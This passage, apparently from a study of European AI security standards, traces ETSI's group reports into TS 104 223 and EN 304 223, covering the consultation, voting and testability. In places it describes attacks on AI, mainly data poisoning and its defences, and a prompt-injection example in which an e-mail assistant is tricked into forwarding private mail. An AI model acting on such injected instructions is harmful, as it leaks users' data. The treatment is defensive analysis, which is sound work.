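| Data extraction | Protect privacy in the data or during training | Limit queries, make confidence scores less precise |

The entry on removing suspect data shows how the survey works. The earliest method it describes is "reject on negative impact", or RONI. The developer trains the model with and without each item of data, compares the results, and discards items that make the model worse. This takes a great deal of computing, because 10,000 items would require roughly 10,000 extra training runs.

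A later version groups the items by source, on the assumption that if one item from a source is poisoned, the others probably are too. The developer then tests groups instead of single items. With an average of 100 items in each group, the 10,000 runs fall to about 100. ETSI reports that this version also gives better results than RONI, but it only works if someone has recorded the sources correctly. The European Standard later required records of this kind for public training data.

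Other defences in the same part of the survey have different limits. TRIM, which repeatedly trains a model on the items that fit it best, performs much better than RONI but works only for linear regression, a simple statistical technique, not for neural networks. Gradient shaping limits how strongly unusual data can influence training. It adds almost no overhead but does not stop strong modern attacks.

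Attackers and defenders sometimes use the same technique. To watermark a model, its owner trains it to give preset answers to secret inputs, which is effectively a harmless backdoor. If a suspected copy gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of theft. Watermarking doesn't prevent theft, and a thief who keeps the copy private may never be caught.

ETSI warned that most of these methods came from academic settings and relied on assumptions that might not hold in practice. It also expected individual defences to become less effective as attacks improved, while the general approaches and the reasons for them would last. Its references include a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs. A standard that required one particular defence could therefore be out of date before suppliers adopted it, but a requirement to protect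 training data from tampering would still make sense.

### From training data to deepfakes

Each of the other main reports covered a narrower topic. For GR SAI 002, the report on training data, ETSI looked for existing rules and found no law, policy or standard that specifically covered the security of the AI data supply chain. Ordinary cybersecurity practice would prevent many attacks, but the group saw value in standards and guidance written for AI data. It concentrated on manipulation, which includes adding malicious items, altering existing ones and changing labels, and left out data theft. The report's references also include a paper on attacks that only change the order in which a model receives its training data.

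The problem statement had treated hardware as a separate threat surface. ETSI (2022) returned to it in GR SAI 006, which covers the defences hardware can provide and the weaknesses it can introduce. The report also covers using AI to protect hardware, for example by detecting counterfeit chips, so it falls under both the first and third parts of the group's subject. ETSI (2022) explained in its announcement that hardware for AI has security requirements beyond the general ones.

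GR SAI 009, published in 2023, deals with the computing platform, the hardware and basic software on which AI applications run. It describes a framework of security components, and the mechanisms they carry out, to protect models and data in storage and in use. The grid is organised by the stages of a model's life, but a platform may support several of those stages at once, so it made sense to treat the platform separately.

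ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2023), or GR SAI 007, sets out steps that let designers "show their working" and open their systems to examination. In its example, a company uses AI to filter job applicants by a personal characteristic, and the required explanations reveal that this is the basis for its decisions. The example concerns unfair design rather than an attack, and the problem statement had described explainability as "more related to assurance and trust than to security". Explainability is still relevant to security, because an operator who cannot tell why a model reached a decision will find it harder to notice that someone has tampered with it.

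ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Automated Manipulation of Multimedia Identity Representations* (2023), or GR SAI 011, analyses the threat deepfakes pose in various attack scenarios, as a basis for technical and organisational countermeasures. In ETSI's announcement, the group's chair, Scott Cadzow, said deepfakes had become a concern because AI had automated manipulations that used to take a lot of manual work (ETSI, 2023). GR SAI 011 was the group's main report on AI as a weapon. It is also closely related to the later committee's societal work, since deepfakes are AI-generated content that can target vulnerable people.

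### What the framing made possible

The clearest benefit was a shared vocabulary. The ontology report takes its terms from the problem statement, and the report on training data uses the same definition of AI. The mitigation report starts from the problem statement's attack types, and the hardware report builds on the group's three earlier reports on threats, data and defences. An engineer can move from one report to the next without learning new terms, although the reports do not always classify an attack the same way.

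The framing also helped to divide the work. One editor could write about data and another about hardware, with a fairly clear idea of where each subject ended. The group had agreed on three of its work items before the problem statement existed, so the statement was not the only reason for this division, but it did give later reports a common starting point.

Leaving out generic problems kept the documents short, and was reasonable because plenty of guidance on ordinary cybersecurity already existed. But attackers can combine ordinary and AI-specific methods, for example by stealing a password to reach a training dataset and then poisoning it. A company that follows only the AI guidance will miss the first step.

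### Prompt injection and agents

The problem statement omits prompt injection, which is understandable in a document from 2020 because the attack was only named in 2022. The more serious problem is that the grid has no good place for it.

If an assistant obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's e-mail and forwards private messages, it breaches confidentiality during deployment. But the confidentiality entry for deployment covers the model and its training data, not private messages. The integrity entry fits better because it covers attackers who force a system to behave in unexpected ways. In the problem statement's terms, the e-mail would be an input attack.

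That label is little help in choosing a defence. The mitigation report's methods against evasion come mostly from research on images, and include compressing or filtering a picture to remove an attacker's changes. But malicious instructions in an e-mail may be ordinary sentences, with nothing to filter out. A designer would do better to restrict what the assistant can do after it reads text from a stranger.

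The problem grows with agents, which are AI systems that can use other programs to send messages, make purchases or run code. The grid covers whether a model works properly and protects confidential information, but an agent can also damage other people's systems. ETSI later reissued the problem statement, which still followed the same stages of machine learning.

In its 2023 activity report, ETSI justified the group's work by the wider concern that autonomous machines may make decisions that harm the people who rely on them. The ontology report also advises anyone assessing a threat to work out how a changed output would affect the rest of the system, its users and the physical world. That is good advice for agents, but none of the eight reports is mainly about an AI system's permissions.

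### Starting from attacks or from harms

The group started from known attacks. Researchers have already demonstrated these, so members need not argue about whether they are possible, and engineers can test defences against them. A list of attacks also works across industries. An attacker can poison a medical scanner's training data in much the same way as a spam filter's, and ETSI said that the group deliberately worked without particular uses in mind. The list also avoids many disputes about values. The problem statement's chapter on ethics notes that opinions on such questions depend on culture, religion and philosophy.

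The weakness is that the list depends on what researchers have chosen to study, which the group itself said differed from what attackers were doing. New types of attack can also appear after the list is finished.

The alternative is to start from what a system can do and the harm that could result. The designer of the e-mail assistant would ask what happens if the assistant sends private messages to the wrong person, and might require the user to approve every new recipient. This would guard against prompt injection, a backdoor or an ordinary software fault, without the designer needing to know which to expect. A group working this way in 2020 could have recommended the same precaution before prompt injection had a name.

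But this approach is harder to turn into a general standard. The worst a spam filter can do is very different from the worst a self-driving car can do, so the drafters would have to write something vague or analyse each use separately. They would also have to decide which harms matter most, which would soon take them into safety and consumer protection, subjects an ISG is supposed to avoid under ETSI's rules.

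Known attacks were probably the better choice for the first reports. The group had no common vocabulary in 2019, and it could agree most easily on attacks that researchers had already described. The case for using known attacks is weaker once a committee starts to write requirements, because a supplier can defend against every listed attack and still give an assistant far more power than it needs.

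## How did the reports and outside guidance become a technical specification?

ETSI published TS 104 223 in April 2025, taking its requirements almost word for word from a British government code of practice. TC SAI, the committee that replaced ISG SAI, separately revised several of that group's reports and reissued them as its own documents. The requirements also went through TC SAI, but they show few signs of the reports' influence.

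### From ISG SAI to TC SAI

In the current Directives, ETSI lets an ISG, a Technical Committee or both propose moving the ISG's work to the committee. The two groups agree which work items the committee needs to continue, and the ISG decides which of its own items to finish and which to stop. The committee must also make sure that its terms of reference cover the subject. The Director-General endorses the proposal, the Board approves it, and the Director-General closes the ISG once the transition is complete. (These are the rules of September 2026, and the 2023 wording may have differed.)

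Participants who are not ETSI members lose their place in such a move, because only members can take part in a committee. Under the rules, the Director-General must therefore encourage them to join ETSI and help them do so. A university laboratory that had worked on ISG SAI's reports as a non-member would have had to join ETSI to continue that work.

TC SAI first met on 4 December 2023. It elected Scott Cadzow, the ISG's last chair, as its chair and adopted 11 work items. ETSI (2023) named the subjects of six. Two were reports that continued the ISG's work, on the traceability of AI models and on collaborative AI. Two more reports covered new subjects and led to ETSI's *Critical Security Controls for Effective Cyber Defence* (2025) and *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI_TC); Global Ecosystem* (2024), which was still a draft a year after the meeting. The other two were specifications,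 on computing platforms and the threat ontology, that built on ISG reports.

ETSI did not mention baseline security requirements. The project code of TS 104 223, the committee's best-known document, ends in 0014, so if the committee numbers its work items in order, this one came after the first 11. The committee probably did not plan it at the start.

To reissue an ISG's report, a committee opens a new work item and treats the full text of the report as a "stable draft" of the new document. The new document can be a Technical Report, a Technical Specification or a European Standard. If the changes are purely editorial, the chair can send the draft straight to the secretariat for publication. Otherwise, the draft goes through the usual approval procedure for its document type. The old report remains available unless the committee withdraws it.

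This saves less time when a report becomes a specification than when one report replaces another, because a Group Report contains no requirements and somebody has to decide what a supplier "shall" do.

These are the clearest successors to the ISG's work:

| ISG SAI's work | TC SAI's successor | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement (GR SAI 004) | TR 104 221, January 2025 | Report |
| Threat ontology (GR SAI 001) | *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* | Specification |
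| Explicability and transparency (GR SAI 007) | TS 104 224 | Specification |
| Computing platform framework (GR SAI 009) | Specification announced in December 2023 | Specification |
| Traceability of AI models | Report announced in December 2023 | Report |
| Collaborative AI | Report announced in December 2023 | Report |

The links for the problem statement and for explicability are inferred from matching titles. ETSI announced the others. The committee chose specifications for subjects where a supplier can follow definite instructions, such as using a set of terms, building a platform or documenting how a system reaches its decisions. The problem statement describes dangers without assigning duties, so it made sense to keep it as a report. ETSI's new version has 24 pages, the same as the original.

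The committee still publishes mostly reports. iTeh's *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC*, a page in an online standards catalogue, lists 17 published documents. Judging by their project codes, 13 are Technical Reports, three are Technical Specifications and one is the European Standard. One of the three listed specifications is TS 104 223, so the catalogue can include only two of the three specifications in the table. Either the catalogue is incomplete or one of those in the table had not yet been published.

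### The British and American guidelines

In November 2023, shortly before TC SAI's first meeting, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, according to the UK government's May 2024 consultation paper, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*.

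According to the advice quoted in the consultation paper, designers should consider how complex a model they need, where its components come from and whether they can explain its outputs. They should also work out what would happen to users and wider society if an AI component were compromised or behaved unexpectedly. This last recommendation starts from possible harms, whereas ISG SAI had started from known attacks.

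The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) based a draft Code of Practice on the guidelines. It planned from the start to take the Code to ETSI, and used "shall" and "should" so that the wording would suit a standard.

DSIT also paid for research. Garraghan (2024) reviewed existing advice in *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* and found 45 different recommendations in 67 sources. A survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it found that 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure. A separate risk assessment collected 22 examples of attacks on AI, of which only a few were real incidents. ISG SAI had found the same shortage of real cases in 2020.

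The survey is decent evidence that businesses needed guidance but weaker evidence for any particular requirement, because 39% of the businesses surveyed had no specific security requirements for AI suppliers and a third were unsure whether they had any.

### The consultation

The consultation ran for 12 weeks, from 15 May to 9 August 2024. DSIT asked 28 closed questions and 22 open ones, and showed respondents each of the draft's 12 principles in full. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reported 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations, though not all respondents answered every question.

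| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with a voluntary code followed by a global standard? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Do you agree with the stakeholder groups? | 109 | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| Do the actions give enough detail? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Is anything missing? | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Would the requirements have financial or other impacts on your organisation? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |

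Between 83% and 90% of respondents supported including each principle. The government wrote that "a majority" had also found the level of detail sufficient, but the figure was 45%. It gave this support as a reason not to add sub-provisions, even though the most common comment, both from people who had answered yes and from those who had answered no, was a request for more detail. It did add a few sub-provisions, including one on encouraging employees to report security risks, but most of the extra detail went into a separate implementation guide.

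The 80% figure should also be read with care, because the government counted each trade association as one response, however many companies it represented. One such association, techUK (2024), which represents British technology companies, reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code, though some agreed with the two-part plan. Other opponents wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately.

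Of the 72 organisations that said where they were headquartered, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America and 11% in Asia. Only 7%, or about five organisations, were in the rest of Europe. That is very few for a text that became a European Standard, although other European countries could comment formally later.

Some respondents wanted the government to work through other standards bodies. The government preferred ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast.

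### What respondents changed

The UK government rewrote much of the draft for its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), though the length hardly changed. The draft had 73 provisions under 12 principles, and the published code has 72 under 13. The new principle covers the end of a system's life. For example, a developer that retires a model must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

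Respondents also objected to the term "data controller", which already has a meaning in data protection law, so DSIT replaced it with "data custodian". Other changes affected what the Code requires:

- The draft required companies to review their AI security training material at least every six months. The final version requires regular reviews without a fixed interval.
- The draft recommended red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. DSIT removed this after respondents called the testing provisions too prescriptive and pointed out that no agreed international framework existed.
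- The ability to restore a system to a known good state went from a requirement to a recommendation.
- Publishing cryptographic hashes, which let a customer check that nobody has altered a model file, went from a recommendation to a requirement.
- The draft recommended logging all inputs and outputs. The final version requires operators to log "system and user actions", which is firmer but less specific.

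The draft did not require systems to be designed to withstand adversarial attacks. A few respondents suggested this requirement, which is now the broadest in the European Standard and the one a supplier has to rely on for prompt injection.

DSIT also removed a provision that would have helped with prompt injection. The draft required effective safeguards around a model's outputs "through non-AI components and processes". For example, an e-mail assistant might need an ordinary program to block messages to unknown recipients, regardless of the model's output. DSIT replaced this requirement with a recommendation to design for human oversight. A person who checks messages can also stop a leak, but only if they look carefully at each one.

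The advice on analysing threats changed in a similar way. The draft quoted the NCSC's suggestion to consider the effects on users and society. The corresponding provision in the final Code instead recommends covering attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. This brought the Code closer to ISG SAI's approach, though nothing in the government's response suggests that the ISG's reports prompted the change.

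### From the Code to TS 104 223

The government published the Code on 31 January 2025. ETSI completed TS 104 223 on 15 April, 74 days later and 18 days ahead of schedule. By comparison, ISG SAI had taken 27 months to complete its threat ontology.

The committee almost certainly started work before January. The government had planned to submit the Code in September 2024. When it published the Code, the law firm Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* already gave the numbers of the two ETSI documents that would follow.

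The wording also supports this. In the May 2024 draft, the provision on protecting sensitive data refers readers to another provision for details. The published Code has no such reference, but the ETSI specification refers readers to its clause on supply chains, which has nothing on how to secure data. ETSI's drafters may have worked from an unpublished version of the Code that still had the reference.

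The technical specification changed very little of the Code's substance. It renumbered the provisions, so that 2.6 in the Code became 5.1.2-6, and removed most references to the UK. "UK consumers" became "consumers", and advice to consult British data protection guidance disappeared. It added notes on how the roles relate to the EU's AI Act. It also left out a table that helped companies work out whether the Code applied to them, which explained, for instance, that a company that only sells other people's models was probably outside the Code's scope.

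The definitions changed more. Of the 19 terms the specification defines, 11 have nearly the same definitions as in the Code. The other eight, including "AI system", "inference" and "training data", apparently come from ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary for AI that the specification lists among its references.

The European Standard oddly provides that developers "can" share a log of changes to system prompts. The Code uses "may" in that provision, and its glossary defines "may" as indicating that something is possible. ETSI uses "can" for possibility, so the drafters seem to have translated the word according to the Code's definition and lost the more natural meaning, permission.

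The drafters also listed 21 outside publications as "normative references", meaning documents needed to apply the specification. The list included an Amazon white paper, a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software toolkit. Taken literally, the heading meant that a supplier would have needed all 21. ETSI correctly moved the whole list to the informative references in the European Standard.

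### What the specification contains

When announcing the specification, ETSI (2025) said it had 13 principles and 72 "trackable principles", meaning the numbered provisions. The 13 principles cover five phases of an AI system's life.

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Staff awareness, design for security, risk management, human responsibility | 26 |
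| Secure development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 |
| Secure deployment | Communication with users | 5 |
| Secure maintenance | Updates, monitoring | 8 |
| Secure end of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 |

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement, marked by the word "shall", and 23 contain only recommendations. The proportion with requirements varies a lot by subject. All six provisions on the supply chain contain requirements, but only one of the five on human responsibility does, and it applies only where a company relies on human oversight to control a risk.

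The phases are a rough guide to when each duty applies. For example, operators have to maintain a plan for handling incidents for as long as they run a system, but the specification lists this requirement under the development phase.

ETSI (2025) also assigns duties by role. Suppose that a hospital buys a model that reads medical scans.

- The company that built the model is the **Developer**. If the hospital adapts the model with its own scans, it becomes a Developer too.
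- The hospital is the **System Operator**, because it runs the model within its own infrastructure.
- It is also a **Data Custodian**, because it controls who may use the patients' data and is responsible for the integrity of that data.
- The doctors who use the system are **End-users**.
- The patients are presumably **Affected Entities**, although the definition covers people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems. The drafters probably meant people affected indirectly, which would fit a patient only loosely.

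Each principle names the roles it mainly applies to. The roles matter most where one organisation knows about a danger and another has to deal with it. If the company cannot fix a weakness in the scan-reading model, it must tell the hospital. The hospital must then include the weakness in its own threat analysis and tell the doctors.

The May 2024 draft of the Code said that End-users were not expected to implement it. The final Code dropped that sentence and named End-users among those who "shall" protect sensitive data, and ETSI kept the requirement. A hospital employee can reasonably be asked to keep patients' scans confidential, but it is hard to see how a supplier could show that every user of its product had done so.

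### The earlier route for consumer devices

Britain had used the same route before. In October 2018 it published a voluntary Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security, with 13 guidelines for internet-connected products such as cameras, toys and door locks. The first guideline was a ban on default passwords. ETSI's cybersecurity committee turned the Code into a Technical Specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019, and into a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020.

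| Step | Consumer devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Final British code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| Technical Specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European Standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| Time from code to European Standard | About 20 months | About 10 months |

The AI requirements took about half as long. That may be because the British officials had done it before, or because the committee made so few changes.

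The government later introduced mandatory security rules for consumer products, based on the 2018 Code, through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. In its AI consultation, it presented that work as an example of British leadership in cybersecurity. For AI, it decided to finish the voluntary Code first and keep regulation under consideration.

The comparison also helps in judging the value of ISG SAI. ETSI produced the consumer standard through an existing committee, without first setting up a temporary group to spend four years on reports. A government with a nearly finished text evidently does not need such a group if a suitable committee can take on the text.

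### How much came from the ISG's reports?

The European Standard cites none of ISG SAI's reports. Its references include the NCSC's guidelines, two frameworks and a catalogue of attacks from NIST, and publications from Google, Cisco and Amazon. They also include security resources from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and MITRE, an American research organisation.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the reference list came from the Code. Mindgard, Garraghan's company, had compiled a bibliography of 19 works for the May 2024 draft, and 16 of them are among the specification's 21 normative references. ETSI's reports may be missing only because Mindgard did not select them. But TC SAI could have added them. It added references to the AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989 and its own companion guide, but not to the new edition of the problem statement, which it had published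 three months earlier.

The origin of the provisions is clearer. In his slides for a *Polish presidency AI workshop*, Cadzow described TS 104 223 as based on the British consultation. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names the NCSC and CISA guidelines and the Code as the two documents behind the European Standard. When ETSI announced the specification, it credited its committee and did not mention the Code. But the European Standard retains a sentence from the Code explaining that End-users are a separate group "because the voluntary Code has placed expectations" on the other roles.

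If the reports had influenced the standard indirectly, their vocabulary would probably appear in it. Of the problem statement's four types of attack, only poisoning appears in the standard as an attack, and any security engineer would have included that. "Evasion" and "backdoor" do not appear, and "reverse engineer" appears only as an ordinary verb. The standard also does not use the ISG's definition of AI.

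The duty to document the sources of public training data is the closest match in substance, because one of the defences that ISG SAI had surveyed works only if developers keep such records. The May 2024 draft recommended that developers document the sources of their training data, and DSIT made this binding for public data when it revised the draft after the consultation. Somebody who knew the ISG's work may have suggested the change, but the government's response does not mention the reports.

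ETSI's companion guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is also unlikely to show much influence from the group reports. It follows the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned from Kainos, a software company, and reviewed with the NCSC. The UK guide's reading list includes work by OWASP, MITRE and NIST, as well as guidance from Singapore's cybersecurity agency.

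The strongest link between the reports and the specification is the people involved. The NCSC helped to found ISG SAI, provided its first vice-chair and, according to the British government, led the work on the data supply chain report. It then co-wrote the 2023 guidelines and worked with DSIT on the Code. Cadzow was the ISG's last chair and chaired the committee from its first meeting. These people very likely learned something from four years of reports, but the documents do not show which ideas they carried over.

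The outside guidance also filled an important gap, since none of the ISG's main reports was mainly about what an AI system is allowed to do. The standard requires developers and operators to assess the risks of the permissions they give a system and to grant only those it needs, a requirement already in the draft that DSIT published in May 2024. For example, an e-mail assistant that can read messages but not send them cannot forward private mail to a stranger, even if an attacker's message tricks it into trying.

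The ISG's main contribution to TS 104 223 was therefore probably the committee that produced it. When the British government wanted to turn its Code into a standard, ETSI already had an AI security committee with an experienced chair and the power to publish specifications and prepare European Standards. The reports had helped to build that committee, even though the committee took the specification's requirements from elsewhere. The UK government (2025) has in turn promised to update its Code to match ETSI's standard.

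## How did the specification become a European Standard?

TS 104 223 already contained all 72 provisions of the later European Standard when ETSI published it in April 2025. But only TC SAI had approved it, and national standards bodies could ignore it or publish standards that contradicted it.

National bodies vote on a European Standard. If it passes, those in the EU and in EFTA, the European Free Trade Association, must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. ETSI also bars national bodies from work that could prejudice a planned European Standard, under a rule called standstill. Standstill starts before the vote, either 60 days after the committee adopts the work item or when drafting begins, whichever is later. The few exceptions include publishing an international standard unchanged where no European one exists. A country that wants another exception must ask ETSI's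 General Assembly, which can take up to six months to answer.

### From draft to vote

The approval procedure works like this:

1. The committee approves a final draft, and its chair sends it to ETSI's secretariat within 14 days.
2. The secretariat checks that the draft follows the drafting rules and prepares it for voting within 30 days.
3. National standards organisations consult people in their own countries, then send in comments and vote. ETSI's chart of approval milestones gave them 90 days in 2025. ETSI shortened the period in September 2026, and it is now 84 days.
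4. If anyone has made a technical comment, ETSI disregards the votes and the committee meets to discuss the comments. It can make minor changes and call a second vote, rewrite the draft and start again, or drop the project.
5. If there are no technical comments and the vote succeeds, the secretariat publishes the standard within ten days, with only editorial changes.

A hospital in Ljubljana that wanted to change a requirement would write to the Slovenian standards body, not to ETSI. In a guide, ETSI (2023) asks national bodies to consider all the views expressed in their country before deciding how to vote. European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests can also comment but cannot vote.

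A national body can vote yes, vote no or abstain. It must give reasons for a no, and it can attach only non-technical comments to a yes or an abstention. So a body that likes a draft but wants to correct one requirement has to vote against the whole document. If anyone disputes whether a comment is technical, the commenter's view prevails. Malta, which has 3 of the 421 votes, could cancel the result of a first vote by itself, and as ETSI words the rule, so could a consumer organisation with no vote.

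This makes a standard easy to delay but not to stop. At the second vote, technical comments no longer cancel the result and ETSI saves them for a future version, so an opponent needs enough votes to defeat the draft.

### The weighted vote

Each country's vote has a fixed weight, roughly in line with its size.

| Votes each | Countries |
|---|---|
| 29 | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom |
| 27 | Poland, Spain |
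| 14 | Romania |
| 13 | Netherlands |
| 12 | Belgium, Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Turkey |
| 10 | Austria, Bulgaria, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| 7 | Croatia, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Lithuania, Norway, Serbia, Slovakia |
| 4 | Albania, Cyprus, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Luxembourg, Slovenia |
| 3 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iceland, Malta, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia |

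A country can use its votes only if a government body there pays ETSI a contribution based on the country's GDP, or if its standards organisation pays a similar fee.

Countries with at least half of the total weight must take part, and an explicit abstention counts as taking part. To pass, a draft needs 71% of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. ETSI calculates this percentage using only the votes of EU and EFTA countries, which hold 343 of the 421 votes.

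Suppose that a draft has reached its second vote, and that eleven countries respond.

| Position | Countries | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| In favour, EU | Germany, Italy, Poland, Romania, Czech Republic, Sweden | 121 |
| Against, EU | France, Netherlands, Belgium | 54 |
| Abstaining, EU | Spain | 27 |
| In favour, outside the EU and EFTA | United Kingdom | 29 |

Countries with 231 of the 421 votes have taken part, which is enough. Of the 175 votes that count towards the result, 121 (69%) are in favour, so the draft fails. With the British votes included, 74% would have been in favour.

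If Belgium had abstained instead of voting against, the draft would have received 121 of 163 votes, also 74%, and passed. France and the Netherlands would then have had to adopt a standard they had opposed. The United Kingdom would have adopted it too, because a standard that passes also applies in countries outside the EU and EFTA that voted for it. Turkey, which did not vote, would not have had to adopt it.

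If every EU and EFTA country voted, it would take 100 votes against a draft to defeat it. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands together have exactly 100. If Belgium replaced the Netherlands in that group, the total would be 99 and the draft would pass.

These weights and thresholds come from the September 2026 Directives. ETSI lists no change to them in that edition, so they probably applied in 2025 too. If so, Britain's 29 votes could not help pass EN 304 223, even though nearly all its provisions came from a British code.

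### One round of voting

Voting on EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI adopted the standard on the day voting closed, published it that month and announced it in January 2026.

People outside the national bodies had less than the full 90 days to comment, because national bodies need some of that time to collect the comments and settle on a position. Lithuania's standards body ran its enquiry on ETSI's draft for 60 days, from 25 September to 24 November. The Slovenian enquiry ended on 30 November.

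The history table in the standard lists only one round of voting. If a technical comment had still stood when voting closed, ETSI would have had to disregard the result, hold a meeting and run a second vote, which lasted 60 days under the rules at the time. If every step had taken the full time allowed, adoption could have slipped to late April 2026. ETSI adopted the standard immediately, so evidently no technical comments still stood, and any country that voted no must have given only non-technical reasons.

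The standard does not include a breakdown of the votes, so the size of the majority is unclear. It was probably large, because a country that seriously objected to a security requirement would normally have a technical reason.

### National adoption

The September draft set national deadlines of three months after publication to announce the standard, and another six months to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards. The final version gives these deadlines as 31 March and 30 September 2026.

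A national body can adopt a European Standard with little work, by publishing the identical text, issuing a sheet that endorses it, or announcing it in an official journal. It does not have to translate the document. Once published or endorsed, the text has the status of a national standard.

At least three countries have done this:

- **Estonia** made ETSI's standard valid from 31 December 2025, 23 days after its adoption. Its standards body does not sell the document and directs readers to a free download.
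- **Slovenia** published it on 6 January 2026. The Slovenian version has a translated title, but the standard itself is in English.
- **Serbia** published ETSI's text on 31 March 2026. Serbia belongs to neither the EU nor EFTA, so it had to adopt the standard only if it had voted in favour. It probably did, although it could also have adopted the text by choice.

The other EU and EFTA countries had to follow by the end of September, and most probably have. Few are likely to have had a conflicting standard to withdraw, since the subject was new. The duty to withdraw conflicting standards does not apply to the British Code of Practice, because it is a government publication and not a national standard.

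### What changed in the text

The 72 provisions in the European Standard are word for word the same as those in the April specification. The 19 definitions are also the same, apart from a full stop. The other changes are in the surrounding material.

| | Specification, April 2025 | Draft, September 2025 | European Standard, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions | 72 | Apparently the same | The same |
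| Normative references | 21 | None | None |
| Informative references | 3 | 25 | 25 |
| Title of the clause on roles | "Audience" | "Stakeholders" | "Stakeholders" |
| Deadlines for national adoption | None | Intervals after publication | Fixed dates |

The provisions in the draft were almost certainly identical too, because those in the earlier and later versions match. The contents pages of the draft and the final standard also give the same page number for each principle.

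ETSI made all the references informative, which was the most useful change, and added a reference to TS 104 216, a separate specification on assessing whether a system conforms to the standard. It also moved the description of the five phases from the scope to the introduction and tidied some sentences.

In the April specification, ETSI declined to guarantee that the document was "technically accurate or sufficient". That sentence is missing from both the September draft and the European Standard, so ETSI must have removed it before any country voted, perhaps as part of a general change to its template.

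The committee and the secretariat had also made all the other changes by September, except those to the deadlines and routine details such as the version number. The national vote had no visible effect on the content.

### Was there a technical review?

In an announcement reprinted in SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, ETSI says the standard was "extensively reviewed" and approved by national standards organisations. According to ETSI, this gives the document a broader international scope and more authority in global markets.

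The claim about authority is well founded, at least in Europe. National bodies that had no part in writing the specification could have rejected it but did not, and it now has the status of a national standard in several countries. The vote changed less outside Europe, where no country has to adopt the standard.

The claim of extensive review is harder to support. It may be fair if it includes the British consultation and the committee's own work, but there is little sign of detailed review during the vote. Several mistakes survived, including the confusing definition of Affected Entities. Two others should have been easy to spot:

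- A provision on checking data refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for rules on open source. That clause covers infrastructure, and none of its provisions mentions open source.
- A developer that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model must securely dispose of it. Read literally, a company that sells a half share in its model has to destroy its own copy. The drafters probably meant copies that the company no longer has a right to keep.

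ETSI could have corrected the wrong cross-reference as an editorial change, even after the vote. The requirement to dispose of a shared model affects what a supplier has to do, so correcting it would have needed a technical comment.

Reviewers may have noticed these problems and not raised them. To object to the disposal requirement, a national body would have had to vote no, and its comment would have cancelled the first vote and delayed the standard by months. A body that thought the document was good enough overall had a strong reason to wait for the next version. It could also have sent non-technical comments with a yes vote, and ETSI would have kept them for a later revision.

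There is little public evidence of what national bodies thought of the draft. ETSI shares their comments with the other national bodies and its own members, but its rules do not require it to publish them. Lithuania's page on the draft showed no comments on 9 November, though its enquiry still had two weeks left. Lithuania had assigned the draft to its telecommunications committee, which may have included few AI specialists.

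The committee told at least one outside body about the vote. ITU's *LS/o/r on notification of ETSI TC SAI activity* (2025) is a reply from ITU-T's security group, dated two days before voting closed. ITU restricts the text to registered users. The group had no formal right to comment or vote in ETSI's procedure, and its reply led to no change in the provisions.

The lack of comments matters because the vote was the first formal opportunity for most of Europe to respond, and few organisations there had answered the British consultation. A second group of experts could have caught errors that British officials and TC SAI had missed. The vote gave the requirements more authority and secured their national adoption, but it probably added little technical scrutiny.

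Becoming a European Standard also made the requirements harder to change. TC SAI could have revised the specification on its own authority. It now needs another national consultation and vote for any change that isn't purely editorial, such as adding a requirement on prompt injection. The committee has to review the standard at least every five years, so it can leave the present text unchanged until December 2030.

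## Can anyone check that the requirements are met?

A supplier that claims to conform to EN 304 223 has to show that it meets the text as it stands. The supplier or an outside body can make this check, called conformity assessment. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post that the British ministry DSIT wrote during the national vote, Hall promised "clear, testable requirements" and easier evidence for audits, but this is true of only some provisions.

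A testable requirement states who must act and describes an act or property that someone else can observe. It also needs a pass criterion, usually the hard part of a requirement for AI systems, so that two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

### From file hashes to risk tolerance

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 is easy to test. Developers "shall" release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. An assessor can download the model, calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. The provision doesn't name an algorithm, so a developer could choose an outdated one. In its implementation guide, ETSI suggests SHA-256 and advises developers of open models to publish the hash in several places, which makes it harder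 for an intruder to replace both the file and the hash.

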